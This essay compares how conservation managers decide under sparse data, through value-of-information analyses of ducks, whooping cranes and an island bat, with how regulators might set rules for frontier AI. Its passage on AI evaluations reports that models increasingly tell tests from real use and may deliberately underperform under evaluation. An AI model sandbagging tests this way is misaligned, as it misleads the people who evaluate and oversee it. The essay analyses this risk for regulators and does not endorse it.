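# How conservation managers decide under sparse data, and what AI regulators can borrow

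## Why some rules must be made before the evidence is in

Conservation managers decide how people may use wild animals and plants and their habitats. Most work for public bodies such as national wildlife agencies, state fish and game departments, tribal authorities and fisheries commissions. Many of their decisions bind other people. In the United States, the federal Fish and Wildlife Service sets the outer limits for hunting migratory birds, and states and tribes set their own seasons within those limits. According to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026), the federal limits cover season dates and lengths, shooting hours, how many birds a hunter may take and possess, and where hunting is allowed. A rule of August 2026 moved these limits into a memorandum that covers three seasons, but the agency still decides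 harvest levels every year.

Other decisions are harder to take back. When an agency lists a species as endangered, it restricts what people may do to the animal and often to the land it needs. When officials set the flow of a dammed river, as on the Tallapoosa in Alabama, they divide water among people who want it for different purposes. Managers sometimes capture the last wild members of a species to breed them in captivity, as American officials did with the California condor in 1987.

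Managers have little data when they make these decisions, partly because they must decide on a schedule. For the 2025 duck season, staff worked from a 2024 count of breeding birds. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) puts the number of mid-continent mallards at 6.61 million, with a standard error of 0.25 million, so the true number was plausibly between 6.1 and 7.1 million. In 2020 and 2021, the pandemic left managers with no usable count of these birds. The agency used model predictions instead, and hunting went ahead.

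Few wild species are counted as thoroughly as ducks. For a rare animal, the experiment that would settle a question may be illegal because it could harm the animals it is meant to help. Officials fighting a disease or an invasive species may refuse experiments that look risky. According to *Efficient Use of Information in Adaptive Management*, postponing management until scientists have analysed their experiments is also rarely best. *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation*, citing earlier work, notes that uncertainty in conservation is hard to quantify and that new information sometimes fails to reduce it. An agency that waits is still making a choice, because it leaves last year's rule in place or leaves the matter without a rule.

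### Frontier AI and the evidence dilemma

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence have a similar problem. They worry most about general-purpose systems, in which a single model can write software, answer medical questions and look for security flaws. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this problem the evidence dilemma. It argues that AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

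Several AI developers faced this dilemma in 2025. Their pre-release tests did not show that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, but could not rule it out. The companies released the models with extra safeguards, without waiting for conclusive evidence.

Williams and Brown (2013), in *Adaptive Management*, describe "wait-and-see" conservation managers, who hold off from intervening for long periods and hope that natural variation will teach them enough. These managers avoid the damage a bad intervention can do, but they learn nothing about what intervention would achieve. An AI regulator who waits for incidents has the same problem, although people disagree sharply about how much evidence should be enough to act on.

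### What managers do not know

American duck managers sort their uncertainty into four sources, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

*Environmental variation* is change in weather and habitat that no rule controls. The number of ponds in the Prairie Pothole Region, a belt of wetlands across the northern plains, varies from year to year, and mallards breed better when water is plentiful. The closest equivalent for AI is the supply of electricity, training data and money. Bengio and colleagues think a shortage of data or energy could slow progress before 2030, and a safety regulator controls neither. The comparison is loose because managers can use decades of pond counts to judge how often dry years come, while no comparable record exists for AI.

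*Partial control* means that a rule only partly determines the outcome it targets. An agency can set the length of the duck season and the daily bag limit, but the number of ducks shot also depends on the weather, the timing of the migration and how often hunters go out. The season is over by the end of January, and if it went badly, the agency can write a stricter one for the next year. In AI the clearest case is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall such a model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use it where nobody is monitoring.

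Managers also see the system imperfectly, which is called *partial observation*. The mallard count, for example, is an estimate with a known margin of error. AI regulators see less, and most tests for dangerous capabilities have no known margin of error. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, a shortfall that Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests to themselves. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. After release, scams, fraud and blackmail with AI are well documented, but nobody has systematic data on how common they are. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that press coverage is an early-warning signal, not a full measure of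 harm.

*Structural uncertainty* is not knowing which explanation of a system is right. For example, biologists have long argued over whether hunting deaths add to other deaths among ducks. If they do, a shorter season leaves more birds alive in spring. If fewer ducks die of natural causes when hunters take more, a shorter season restricts hunters but saves few birds. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service observes that this kind of uncertainty makes decisions more contentious. That is plausible, since each side can cite an explanation under which the other side's rule is pointless.

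A similar argument in AI concerns the speed of research. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks what follows if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year, whereas regulators have longer if the acceleration does not compound. One estimate of the current speed cannot show whether it will.

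*Four conservation challenges and a synthesis* (Williams and Brown, 2023) adds to these the problem of systems whose dynamics change, so that old data no longer describe them. AI has the same problem. Since early 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A rule tied to the size of the initial training run therefore tracks capability less well than it once did.

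All of this is still manageable if people can list the rival explanations and put a probability on each, as duck managers can. Under *deep uncertainty*, people cannot agree on the explanations and their probabilities, or cannot even list them. One response is to look for a rule that works tolerably well whatever turns out to be true, rather than the best rule. *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty*, for instance, simulated catch rules under different climate scenarios and different models of how fish stocks replenish themselves, and searched for the combinations that met the objectives. Frontier AI looks closer to deep uncertainty than to duck management. Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress, and warn of "unknown unknowns" that nobody is yet considering.

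### The parts of a decision

A manager can still reason carefully about a decision of this kind by writing down its parts.

- *Objectives*: what the decision is for. For the mid-continent mallards it is the largest total harvest over the long run, which requires that the population survive.
- *Options*: the actions on the table, such as a closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal season.
- *Explanations*: the rival accounts of how the system works, each of which gives a prediction for every option.
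- *Weights*: the probability that the manager gives each explanation. A prior weight is the probability before new data arrive.

Explanations and weights are matters for scientists, but the choice of objectives belongs to society or the officials who act for it. *Using the R package popharvest to assess the sustainability of offtake*, a paper on bird hunting, warns that conservation decisions often mix up the two. The warning also applies to AI, where two people who disagree about a forecast may really disagree about how much risk to accept for the benefits.

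An invented example shows how the parts fit together. An agency must choose between a short and a long duck season, and it scores each outcome from 0 to 100 by how well it meets the objective. If hunting deaths add to other deaths, the short season scores 80 and the long one 40. If falling natural deaths make up for the hunting, the short season scores 60 and the long one 90. Call the weight on the first explanation *w*. The expected scores are:

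- short season: 80*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 + 20*w*
- long season: 40*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 50*w*

The two are equal when *w* is 3/7, or about 0.43. The short season is the better choice above that value, and the long season is better below it. Two biologists who put *w* at 0.5 and 0.8 disagree about the science, but both should vote for the short season. The agency can set its rule without settling that disagreement, as long as it knows whether *w* is above or below 0.43.

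### How much time there is

One of the most important probabilities for AI regulators to estimate is that of very rapid progress, because the pace of progress determines how many chances they will get to correct a mistake. Forecasters' timelines for AI differ by decades.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end of the range. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the group's revised dates on 10 November. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates from a poll of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, but the two sets of dates are forecasts of different things.

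| | Lifland and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| When they forecast | Published 10 November 2026 | Polled 20 April to 11 May 2026 |
| Main milestone | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI | Artificial general intelligence: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour |
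| Date | Likely in 2027 | Median expert 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065); median superforecaster 2047 |
| Condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown | That most panellists come to agree before 2100 that it exists, to which the median expert gives 80% |

Differences in definition explain only part of the gap. A company could have a superhuman researcher in its own laboratory well before anyone sold a system that met the panel's test, and longer still before most of a panel agreed that it had. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such AI would need at least as much ability as the panel's milestone requires. The median expert's answers, multiplied together, give that milestone only about a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), though this figure is rough.

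The dates of the forecasts also matter, because the panel answered six months before METR published the estimate that was the biggest single reason the AI Futures Project changed its mind. The group's own model, even on its most aggressive settings, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as the METR report implied. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had described its authors' timelines as little changed. Three months later, the most bullish of them went from giving an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 to thinking one likely in 2027.

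The panel may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its median expert also forecast that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task an AI could complete 80% of the time would take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before polling closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. On the other hand, Lifland and colleagues wrote in a hurry and say that their modelling may contain errors. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several of them extend the same recent trend, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

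"Short timelines" refers to the view that AI able to replace top human experts may arrive within a few years. Regulators can take this view seriously without being convinced of it. If they choose a rule that won't take effect until 2035, they are relying on the view being wrong.

### Three practices and a test for borrowing them

Conservation managers have developed several ways of acting under these conditions, three of which look useful for AI. Adaptive management means making a repeated decision in a way that tests rival explanations, so that each result improves the next decision. American duck managers have done this since 1995. The value of information is how much better a manager can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it. Triage means ranking what to protect by the expected gain for the resources spent, and accepting that some things will get little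 or nothing. *Six Common Mistakes in Conservation Priority Setting* makes the general point that finite resources force hard choices.

A practice will work for AI if the conditions that made it work in conservation also hold for AI. Every source of uncertainty above has some counterpart in AI, but a regulator can't tell from that alone whether the remedy will work.

The test also requires that the practice worked in conservation, which nobody should assume. In their 2013 article, Williams and Brown concede that adaptive management has produced relatively few success stories in forty years. They say it needs a system that responds to management, uncertainty about how the system responds, monitoring good enough to show the result, and a way to use that result in the next decision. Where these are missing, they say, another approach may be cheaper and more useful.

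Learning this way also takes time. Duck managers have had about thirty annual rounds. An AI regulator who starts now could have more than twenty rounds before the panel's milestone if its median expert is right, but may have only one before a company no longer needs human researchers if Lifland and colleagues are right.

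## Working out which unknowns would change the decision

In the duck example, the agency could choose the short season without settling the argument about hunting deaths. It might still want to settle it, because a good study could show that the long season is better. The study's value depends on how likely it is to change the season and how much better the new season would be. A study that doesn't change the season doesn't improve this decision, even if biologists learn a lot about ducks from it.

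### Perfect information

For the biologist who gives a weight of 0.5 to the explanation that hunting deaths add to other deaths, the best choice today is the short season, with an expected score of 70. If she could learn the truth before choosing, half the time she would find that hunting deaths do add to the others, keep the short season and score 80. The other half of the time she would find that they don't, switch to the long season and score 90. Her average would be 85, so learning the truth first is worth 15 points.

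That figure is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. In words, it is the average score of a manager who learns which explanation is right and then chooses, minus the expected score of the best choice now. Write *a* for an action, *s* for an explanation, *U*(*a*, *s*) for the score of that action if that explanation is right, and E for an average weighted by the probabilities. Then:

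EVPI = E[maxₐ *U*(*a*, *s*)] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *s*)]

For the first term, the manager picks the best action under each explanation and then averages the scores. For the second, the manager averages each action's scores across the explanations and then picks the single action with the highest average. EVPI is never negative, and it is zero whenever one action is best under every explanation, even if nobody knows which explanation is right.

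The other biologist, who puts the weight at 0.8, gets an EVPI of only 6, because he sees a one-in-five chance that learning the truth would make him switch. EVPI peaks at about 17 for someone who puts the weight at 0.43, where the two seasons tie.

If the scores are in money, EVPI is also the most anyone should pay for an answer. Runge (2020), in *Identifying Decision-Relevant Uncertainty*, retells an old example about whether to build artificial spawning channels for sockeye salmon. Without channels the fishery is worth $240 million. With them it is worth $564 million if the salmon respond well and $135 million if they don't. At even odds, building averages $349.5 million, so the manager should build. A manager who knew the answer in advance would build only if the salmon would respond well, and would average $402 million, so no study of the question is worth more than $52.5 million.

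Runge, of the U.S. Geological Survey, calls an uncertainty decision-relevant if resolving it would lead to a different choice. Many uncertainties have a large effect on the outcome, but resolving them would not change the choice.

### Partial answers and unreliable studies

Often a manager can resolve only one part of the uncertainty, *sᵢ*, and must still average over the rest. The gain from doing so is the partial EVPI:

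partial EVPI = E[maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *s*) | *sᵢ*]] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *s*)]

The upright bar means "given", so the inner average covers whatever the manager still does not know. Calculating this for each unknown separately gives a ranking of what to study, although the partial values do not usually add up to the total.

Other studies address the whole question but may get it wrong. If *x* is the result of the study, the expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is:

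EVSI = E[maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *s*) | *x*]] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *s*)]

The manager does this calculation before the study starts by listing every result the study might give, working out how each one would change the weights, choosing the best action in each case and averaging the scores.

Suppose a duck study points to the right explanation 80% of the time. It would move the biologist at 0.5 to either 0.8, where she would choose the short season, or 0.2, where she would choose the long one. Her average would rise from 70 to 78, so the study is worth 8 points to her. It is worth nothing to the biologist at 0.8, because even a result that went against him would only lower his weight to 0.5, where he would still choose the short season. Perfect information was worth 6 points to him, but this study isn't accurate enough to change his choice.

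None of these formulas counts the harm that happens while a manager waits for the answer.

### The whooping cranes of Necedah

The best-known use of these formulas in conservation concerns the whooping crane, which had fewer than 400 individuals left in the wild in late 2008. In 2001 American agencies and non-profit groups began building a new flock in the eastern United States. Keepers in crane costumes raised the chicks, and ultralight aircraft led them from Necedah National Wildlife Refuge in Wisconsin to Florida for their first winter. By October 2009 the flock had about 86 birds. Adults survived well but hardly bred. Up to the spring of 2009 biologists had recorded 41 nests with eggs, of which three hatched chicks and only one produced a chick that lived long enough to fly. Most of the other pairs had abandoned their nests during incubation, and nobody knew why.

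*Which uncertainty?* (Runge, Converse and Lyons, 2011) describes a four-day workshop in March 2009 where the refuge manager met crane experts. The group began with four objectives: more breeding pairs on the refuge, more fledged young per pair, better adult survival and better body condition before the autumn migration. The experts put about 60% of the weight on fledged young.

The group then listed 34 hypotheses for the breeding failure. Each expert divided 34 points among them, and the eight hypotheses with the most points went forward. Each expert then divided 40 points among those eight according to how strongly they believed each one, and could revise their scores after hearing the others' evidence. The average scores became the prior weights.

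Most of the seven strategies came from asking what would work best if each hypothesis were true. The refuge could carry on as before, kill the black flies that torment birds on their nests, swap eggs for ones closer to hatching, restore meadows for more food, or drain and burn some wetlands each April. It could also stop removing eggs from nests that looked abandoned, or keep people away from the nests.

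Ten experts then predicted how each strategy would do on each objective under each hypothesis, or 224 numbers per person. This is expert elicitation, a structured way of getting estimates from people where no data exist. In the first of three rounds, the experts answered independently. In the second, they discussed the collected answers and could change their own. They answered once more by email after the workshop.

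Restoring meadows had the highest combined score, 0.590 on a scale from 0 to 1. Draining and burning scored 0.475, and carrying on as before scored 0.106. If the manager knew which hypothesis was right before choosing, the expected score would rise to 0.707. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was therefore 0.117, an improvement of about 20%. Nearly all of that gain came from fledged young, whose expected number per pair would rise from 0.185 to 0.232, while adult survival and body condition would barely change.

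Multiplying each weight by the gain from switching strategies shows where that 0.117 came from:

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Best strategy if true | Its score | Score of restoring meadows | Weight × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies drive birds off nests | 29.1% | Stop removing eggs | 0.589 | 0.373 | 0.063 |
| Too little food on the refuge | 22.8% | Restore meadows | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0 |
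| Rearing by costumed humans | 11.9% | Keep people away | 0.485 | 0.429 | 0.007 |
| Human disturbance | 10.0% | Swap eggs | 0.740 | 0.363 | 0.038 |
| Birds too young | 9.4% | Restore meadows | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0 |
| Too little food all year | 6.6% | Restore meadows | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0 |
| Too little food in winter or on migration | 5.9% | Restore meadows | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0 |
| Removal of eggs by biologists | 4.4% | Swap eggs | 0.662 | 0.436 | 0.010 |

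The experts thought lack of food on the refuge was the second most likely explanation, yet testing it was worth almost nothing because, if it was true, the manager should restore meadows, which he was going to do anyway. The black fly explanation accounted for 54% of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), and human disturbance for 32%.

Restoring meadows was also a poor way to learn. If the refuge could measure results very precisely, it would learn the most by killing flies. With ordinary measurement error, it would learn the most by ending egg removal or swapping eggs. A manager who cared only about this year would restore meadows, but one who expected to decide again every year might do something else first.

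Some of the predictions behind these figures look odd. The experts thought the best response to a black fly problem was to stop removing eggs, not to kill flies. They also thought that if people were disturbing the nests, swapping eggs would work far better than keeping people away. Runge and colleagues say they cannot explain some of the patterns, and suggest that tired experts may not have noticed what their numbers implied. The odd predictions matter because the two hypotheses they concern account for 86% of the EVPI. If killing flies, with its predicted value of 0.425, had been the best response to flies, testing the fly hypothesis would have been worth about 0.015 instead of 0.063.

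The choice of meadows was more robust in another respect, because every expert's weighting of the objectives led to it. But the analysis used the experts' average predictions, and nobody checked whether the choice would stay the same using one expert's predictions at a time.

### What the cranes did next

Bolam (2018) reports in *Addressing Uncertainty and Limited Data in Conservation Decision-Making* that the analysis was part of the reason for a controlled experiment on black flies, after which agencies moved new releases to areas with fewer flies. This account is not entirely independent, because Runge co-authored the journal article based on Bolam's chapter on the subject.

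Barzen, Converse and colleagues reported the experiment in *Examination of multiple working hypotheses to address reproductive failure* (2018). When researchers suppressed the flies, the probability that a nest would hatch doubled, so the experts had been right to single out that hypothesis. But overall reproduction did not improve, because hatching more chicks did not lead to more surviving young. Barzen and colleagues concluded that controlling flies would not be enough to make the population grow satisfactorily, and that the experiment had helped them see this sooner.

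With chicks from only three nests, the experts at the 2009 workshop had little reason to ask why chicks died, so they concentrated on why nests failed. Converse, Strobel and Barzen (2019), in *Reproductive failure in the Eastern Migratory Population*, ran separate value-of-information analyses for nests and for chicks, and argued that flies were probably not the only cause of nest failure. A follow-up chapter by Converse, *Prioritizing uncertainties to improve management of a reintroduction program* (2020), reports that the causes of poor breeding were still substantially uncertain in 2015, after years of research and changes in management. Converse had experts refine the hypotheses and predict nesting success and fledging success separately, then recalculated which unknowns were worth studying, because the first list had gone out of date once managers acted on it.

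The managers' current approach was not among the seven strategies. *EMP field team annual report 2025* (Gordon, Laack and colleagues, 2026) describes how field staff took 15 eggs from eight first nests in 2025 so that the pairs would nest again after the black flies had gone. The experts had predicted that nearly the opposite would work best against flies. An EVPI calculation can only compare the options people have thought of. Nesting has improved, according to the International Crane Foundation's *From Egg to Fledge*, but few chicks survive and the flock still depends on captive-reared birds. The flock had about 68 cranes in 2025, fewer than in 2009.

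### From one flock to 976 species and communities

Nicol, Brazill-Boast and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity*, applied the same reasoning to 20 threats facing 976 threatened species and ecological communities across the Australian state of New South Wales. For each threat, the choice was between managing it and doing nothing. Of the 261 experts they invited, 66 estimated how well the best available management would control a threat, and how likely groups of similar species were to persist for 100 years with and without it.

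With current knowledge, management would raise a species' chance of persisting by an average of 3.3 percentage points over doing nothing. If managers knew in advance where management would work, the gain would be 12.6 points. The difference, 9.3 points, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). It was small for invasive plants, which managers already understand well enough to start removing. It was largest for frequent fire and for *Phytophthora cinnamomi*, a plant disease, at more than 14 points each.

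More surprisingly, the partial EVPI for how well management would reduce a threat was almost zero. Nicol and colleagues assumed that management could not make the threat itself worse and left out its cost, so a manager choosing between action and inaction would act whatever the answer. They acknowledge that this result comes partly from comparing only two options, and that it might change if managers had to choose between threats. Knowing how species would respond was worth more, because some might do better if managers left the threat alone. Learning how species fare without management was worth about as much as learning how they fare with it.

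A high EVPI may largely reflect how little the expert knew. Suppose an expert has no idea how likely a species is to persist, with or without management, and treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely in both cases. If the two probabilities are independent, the formula gives an EVPI of about 16.7 points. The EVPI for fire was 14.8 points, based on one expert's estimates. A high EVPI also does not show that a study could find the answer. Nicol and colleagues say that fire is notoriously hard to study, and they did not include the cost of research.

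Few conservation managers seem to use value-of-information analysis. Bolam searched the literature up to July 2017 and found 1,225 references, of which only 30 applied the method to a conservation problem. Six of the 30 used expert elicitation, and six calculated the value of an imperfect study. None stated whether anyone would use the results in management. Many estimates of the expected value of perfect information were also smaller than Bolam expected. In a study of koalas, resolving the uncertainty was never worth more than 1.7% of the budget. Bolam wonders whether people overestimate the value of research or whether analysts consider too narrow a range of uncertainty.

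### A worked example for AI

Suppose a regulator must choose between light and strict rules for a new AI model. The regulator thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the model gives attackers serious help. If it does, light rules lead to a loss of 100. Strict rules prevent that loss but cause a loss of 10 whether or not the model helps attackers.

| | Serious help (0.2) | No serious help (0.8) | Expected loss |
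|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Strict rules | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best choice if the regulator knows the truth | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Without more information, the regulator should choose strict rules and expect to lose 10. With perfect information the expected loss is 2, so the EVPI is 8.

If the loss rises from 100 to 1,000, light rules have an expected loss of 200, but strict rules still cost 10 and a regulator who knows the truth still expects to lose 2. The EVPI stays at 8 because strict rules were already the better choice. Knowing the truth would only let the regulator drop unnecessary rules from a harmless model, which saves 10 with probability 0.8. The developers who added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 were in much the same position.

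In general, strict rules are better when the probability of serious help exceeds the burden of the rules divided by the loss they prevent. If the burden is 10, the threshold is 10% for a loss of 100 and 1% for a loss of 1,000.

Real tests are imperfect, and their value depends heavily on the size of the loss. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of harmless ones. After a clean result, the probability of serious help falls from 20% to about 5%. If the loss is 100, that is low enough for light rules, and the test is worth 3.6. If the loss is 1,000, 5% is still far above the tipping point, so the regulator would keep strict rules whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing.

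If the test still clears 90% of harmless models, it has some value at a loss of 100 as long as it misses fewer than 40% of dangerous ones. At a loss of 1,000, it must miss fewer than about 3.6%.

### What tests of AI models can tell a regulator

In AI, these studies are mostly evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. EU law also requires that such demands be proportionate. To judge this, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, would have a regulator weigh an evaluation's "informational value" against its burden on the developer. Several of them work at the European AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. They say there is no agreed method yet for weighing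 the two.

Their informational value measures how much an evaluation reveals about a risk, based on whether the test is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. This is not quite the same as the value of information, because a test could meet all four criteria and still leave the regulator's decision unchanged. A test that every new model already passes fails on sensitivity, and it also has no value in the conservation sense, because the regulator knows the result in advance.

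Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap, easy tests. HonestCyberEval, an evaluation of hacking ability, points the model to code with planted flaws. A model that cannot exploit a flaw even with this help is unlikely to find and exploit one in real software, so a clear failure may be enough to rule out elevated risk. If the model succeeds, the regulator can ask for harder and more expensive tests.

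This depends on a model's failure in a test reflecting a real lack of ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can show what a model can do but not what it cannot. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common kind. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The model is old, but the problem largely remains because developers now get more of their gains from work done after initial training.

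The two papers differ over how often tests miss a dangerous model. When the potential loss is moderate, a regulator can tolerate a fairly high miss rate, and the advice to start with easy tests looks sensible. When the loss is enormous, the miss rate has to be tiny, but for most tests of dangerous capabilities it is unknown. Evaluations can firmly establish that a model is dangerous, but that finding changes nothing if the regulator has already chosen strict rules. Only a convincing clean result would change the decision. Finding a dangerous capability is much more valuable where light rules are in force, perhaps for political reasons.

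A model may also behave differently under test. Barnett and Thiergart warn that an AI system with harmful aims might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. They think extra training could expose hidden abilities where people can supply examples of the skill, but not where the model is more able than humans. The worry was largely theoretical when they wrote, but models have since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Black flies behave the same whether or not anyone is studying them, whereas the miss rate for AI tests could rise as models become more capable. A test that worked on last year's models might therefore be much less reliable on this year's.

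An AI regulator often depends on the developer for test results, whereas a refuge manager can count nests directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that without well-designed evaluations governments may rely on "selectively reported information". Suppose that a developer runs five independent tests, each as good as the imperfect one above, and publishes only the best result. A dangerous model now has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean result, so a clean result lowers the regulator's probability of serious help only from 20% to 14%. Strict rules are still better even when the loss is only 100, so the test, which would otherwise have been worth 3.6, is worth nothing. Seeing all five results would put the regulator in a much better position and would not require any new science.

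### Disagreement about the numbers

The ten crane experts disagreed, but averaging their views was at least defensible. AI experts disagree much more, as their forecasts of AI progress show. Suppose one expert puts the probability of serious help at 0.02 and another at 0.6, with a loss of 100. The first wants light rules and has an EVPI of 1.8, while the second wants strict rules and has an EVPI of 4. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.31 and an EVPI of 6.9, which is higher than either expert's because the average hides that each is fairly sure what a study would find. A regulator who reports only the average may commission a study that neither expert thinks is worth much.

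Higher stakes can make this disagreement matter less. If the loss is 1,000, the tipping point is 1%, so both experts should choose strict rules.

Decision-makers have to agree on how to measure loss before they can value information. Runge and colleagues valued information about whooping cranes at 0.117 on a scale they invented, and they say the number is hard to translate into dollars. They judged the cranes so important that the information had to be worth its cost. An AI regulator can't do that, because the people who pay for strict rules are often not the people an attack would harm. The koala study in Bolam's review avoided the problem by calculating how much extra budget would produce the same population growth without the information. A regulator could similarly estimate how much extra spending on safeguards would reduce risk as much as a test would, but only if someone can measure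 the reduction in risk. Whoever sets the scale also decides what is worth studying. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* explains that the expected value of perfect information identifies the uncertainties that "matter most", and that what matters depends on the value people place on the results of each action.

The table also leaves out any explanation that nobody has thought of. Runge and colleagues admit that EVPI cannot be calculated for unknowns that people cannot describe. Under deep uncertainty, the result may look more precise than it is, and frontier AI is closer to that situation than duck hunting is.

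Runge and colleagues have a good reply to anyone who thinks that this makes the exercise pointless. A decision-maker who wants to choose rationally already needs explanations, predictions and weights, and elicitation only brings them into the open. People can then see what they disagree about. Consider three officials who fill in the AI table:

| | Chance of serious help | Loss under light rules | Cost of strict rules | Choice | EVPI |
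|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.02 | 100 | 10 | Light | 1.8 |
| Ben | 0.02 | 1,000 | 10 | Strict | 9.8 |
| Carla | 0.30 | 100 | 50 | Light | 15 |

Anna and Ben agree exactly on how likely the model is to be dangerous, but they would vote differently because they disagree about how bad an attack would be. No test of the model will settle that. Carla would vote with Anna, even though she thinks the model is fifteen times as likely to be dangerous as Anna and Ben do, because she also thinks strict rules are expensive. She has the most to gain from a good test, but she would also change her vote without one if somebody showed her that the rules cost less than 30.

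## Deciding how long to wait

Field surveys take years, and a declining species keeps declining in the meantime, so a test can be worth the money but not the delay. Australian officials faced this problem twice at almost the same time, with a bat and a parrot.

### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a small bat that lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory of 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean. It was common in 1984, but by 1998 surveys had shown a marked decline, and biologists did not know why. They suspected several introduced species, including rats, wolf snakes, giant centipedes and yellow crazy ants, and could not rule out disease.

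*Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) traces what the government did next. The table combines dates from that paper with figures from the papers of the Threatened Species Scientific Committee, the expert body that advises Australia's environment minister.

| Date | State of the bat | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Down about 75% in ten years; on that trend, extinct by 2008 | Paid for research into the cause |
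| 2006 | Gone from more than 80% of its former range | Listed it as critically endangered |
| 2007 | 500 to 1,000 bats left | Asked a zoo and a wildlife park about captive breeding |
| January 2009 | Probably fewer than 20 left | Received a report calling for immediate capture |
| February 2009 | | Ordered a trial on a related species |
| 1 July 2009 | | Ordered the capture |
| August 2009 | One bat found; last call on 26 August | Failed to catch it |

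In 2006 scientists who monitored the bat urged the minister to catch the remaining animals and breed them while others looked for the cause. Martin and colleagues list four courses that were open at that point:

- start captive breeding immediately;
- go on studying and managing the suspected threats, which would doom the bat but might help other species on the island;
- decide openly to do nothing, and spend the money on saving species elsewhere;
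- avoid or delay a decision.

They conclude that officials in effect took the last course.

The committee's papers make the delay look less like indecision. In September 2006 it advised spending first on finding or stopping the cause of the decline, and mentioned captive breeding only as one of several "radical" steps that might become necessary. In January 2009 Lindy Lumsden, a bat specialist hired by the government, recommended catching the remaining bats at once for a ten-year breeding programme costing A$4.9 million. According to the environmental news site Mongabay, she warned that the species was likely to be extinct within six months. The committee agreed that extinction in the wild was almost inevitable, but it advised testing the method first on a common mainland bat, with three months to show that people could safely catch and keep it. The minister, Peter Garrett, accepted this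 advice and said that nobody knew how to keep pipistrelles alive for breeding.

Officials were therefore waiting to learn what was killing the bats and whether captive breeding would work. The cause was not relevant to the decision, because a captive bat would be out of reach of any of the suspected predators, whether snake, ant or centipede.

It did matter whether captive breeding would work, and the evidence was mixed. One biologist had struggled to hand-feed pipistrelles in the 1980s, but an expert group that the minister set up in February heard that Australian zoos had already bred four species of insect-eating bat to the third generation. However, a three-month trial that began in mid-February could not finish before mid-May, and Lumsden estimated that hardly any pipistrelles would be left to catch by then. The committee also worried that the founding group would be too small. Waiting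 had caused much of that problem, since at least 500 bats had still been alive two years earlier.

The expert group recommended capture on 28 June, and the government agreed three days later. Searchers then spent four weeks in the field and found a single bat.

### The parrot and its recovery team

The orange-bellied parrot breeds in south-west Tasmania and spends the winter on the mainland coast. A recovery team of state and federal agencies, researchers and volunteers formed in 1983. In 1984 biologists thought that fewer than 150 of the parrots were left in the wild, and in 1986 the first captive flock was being established.

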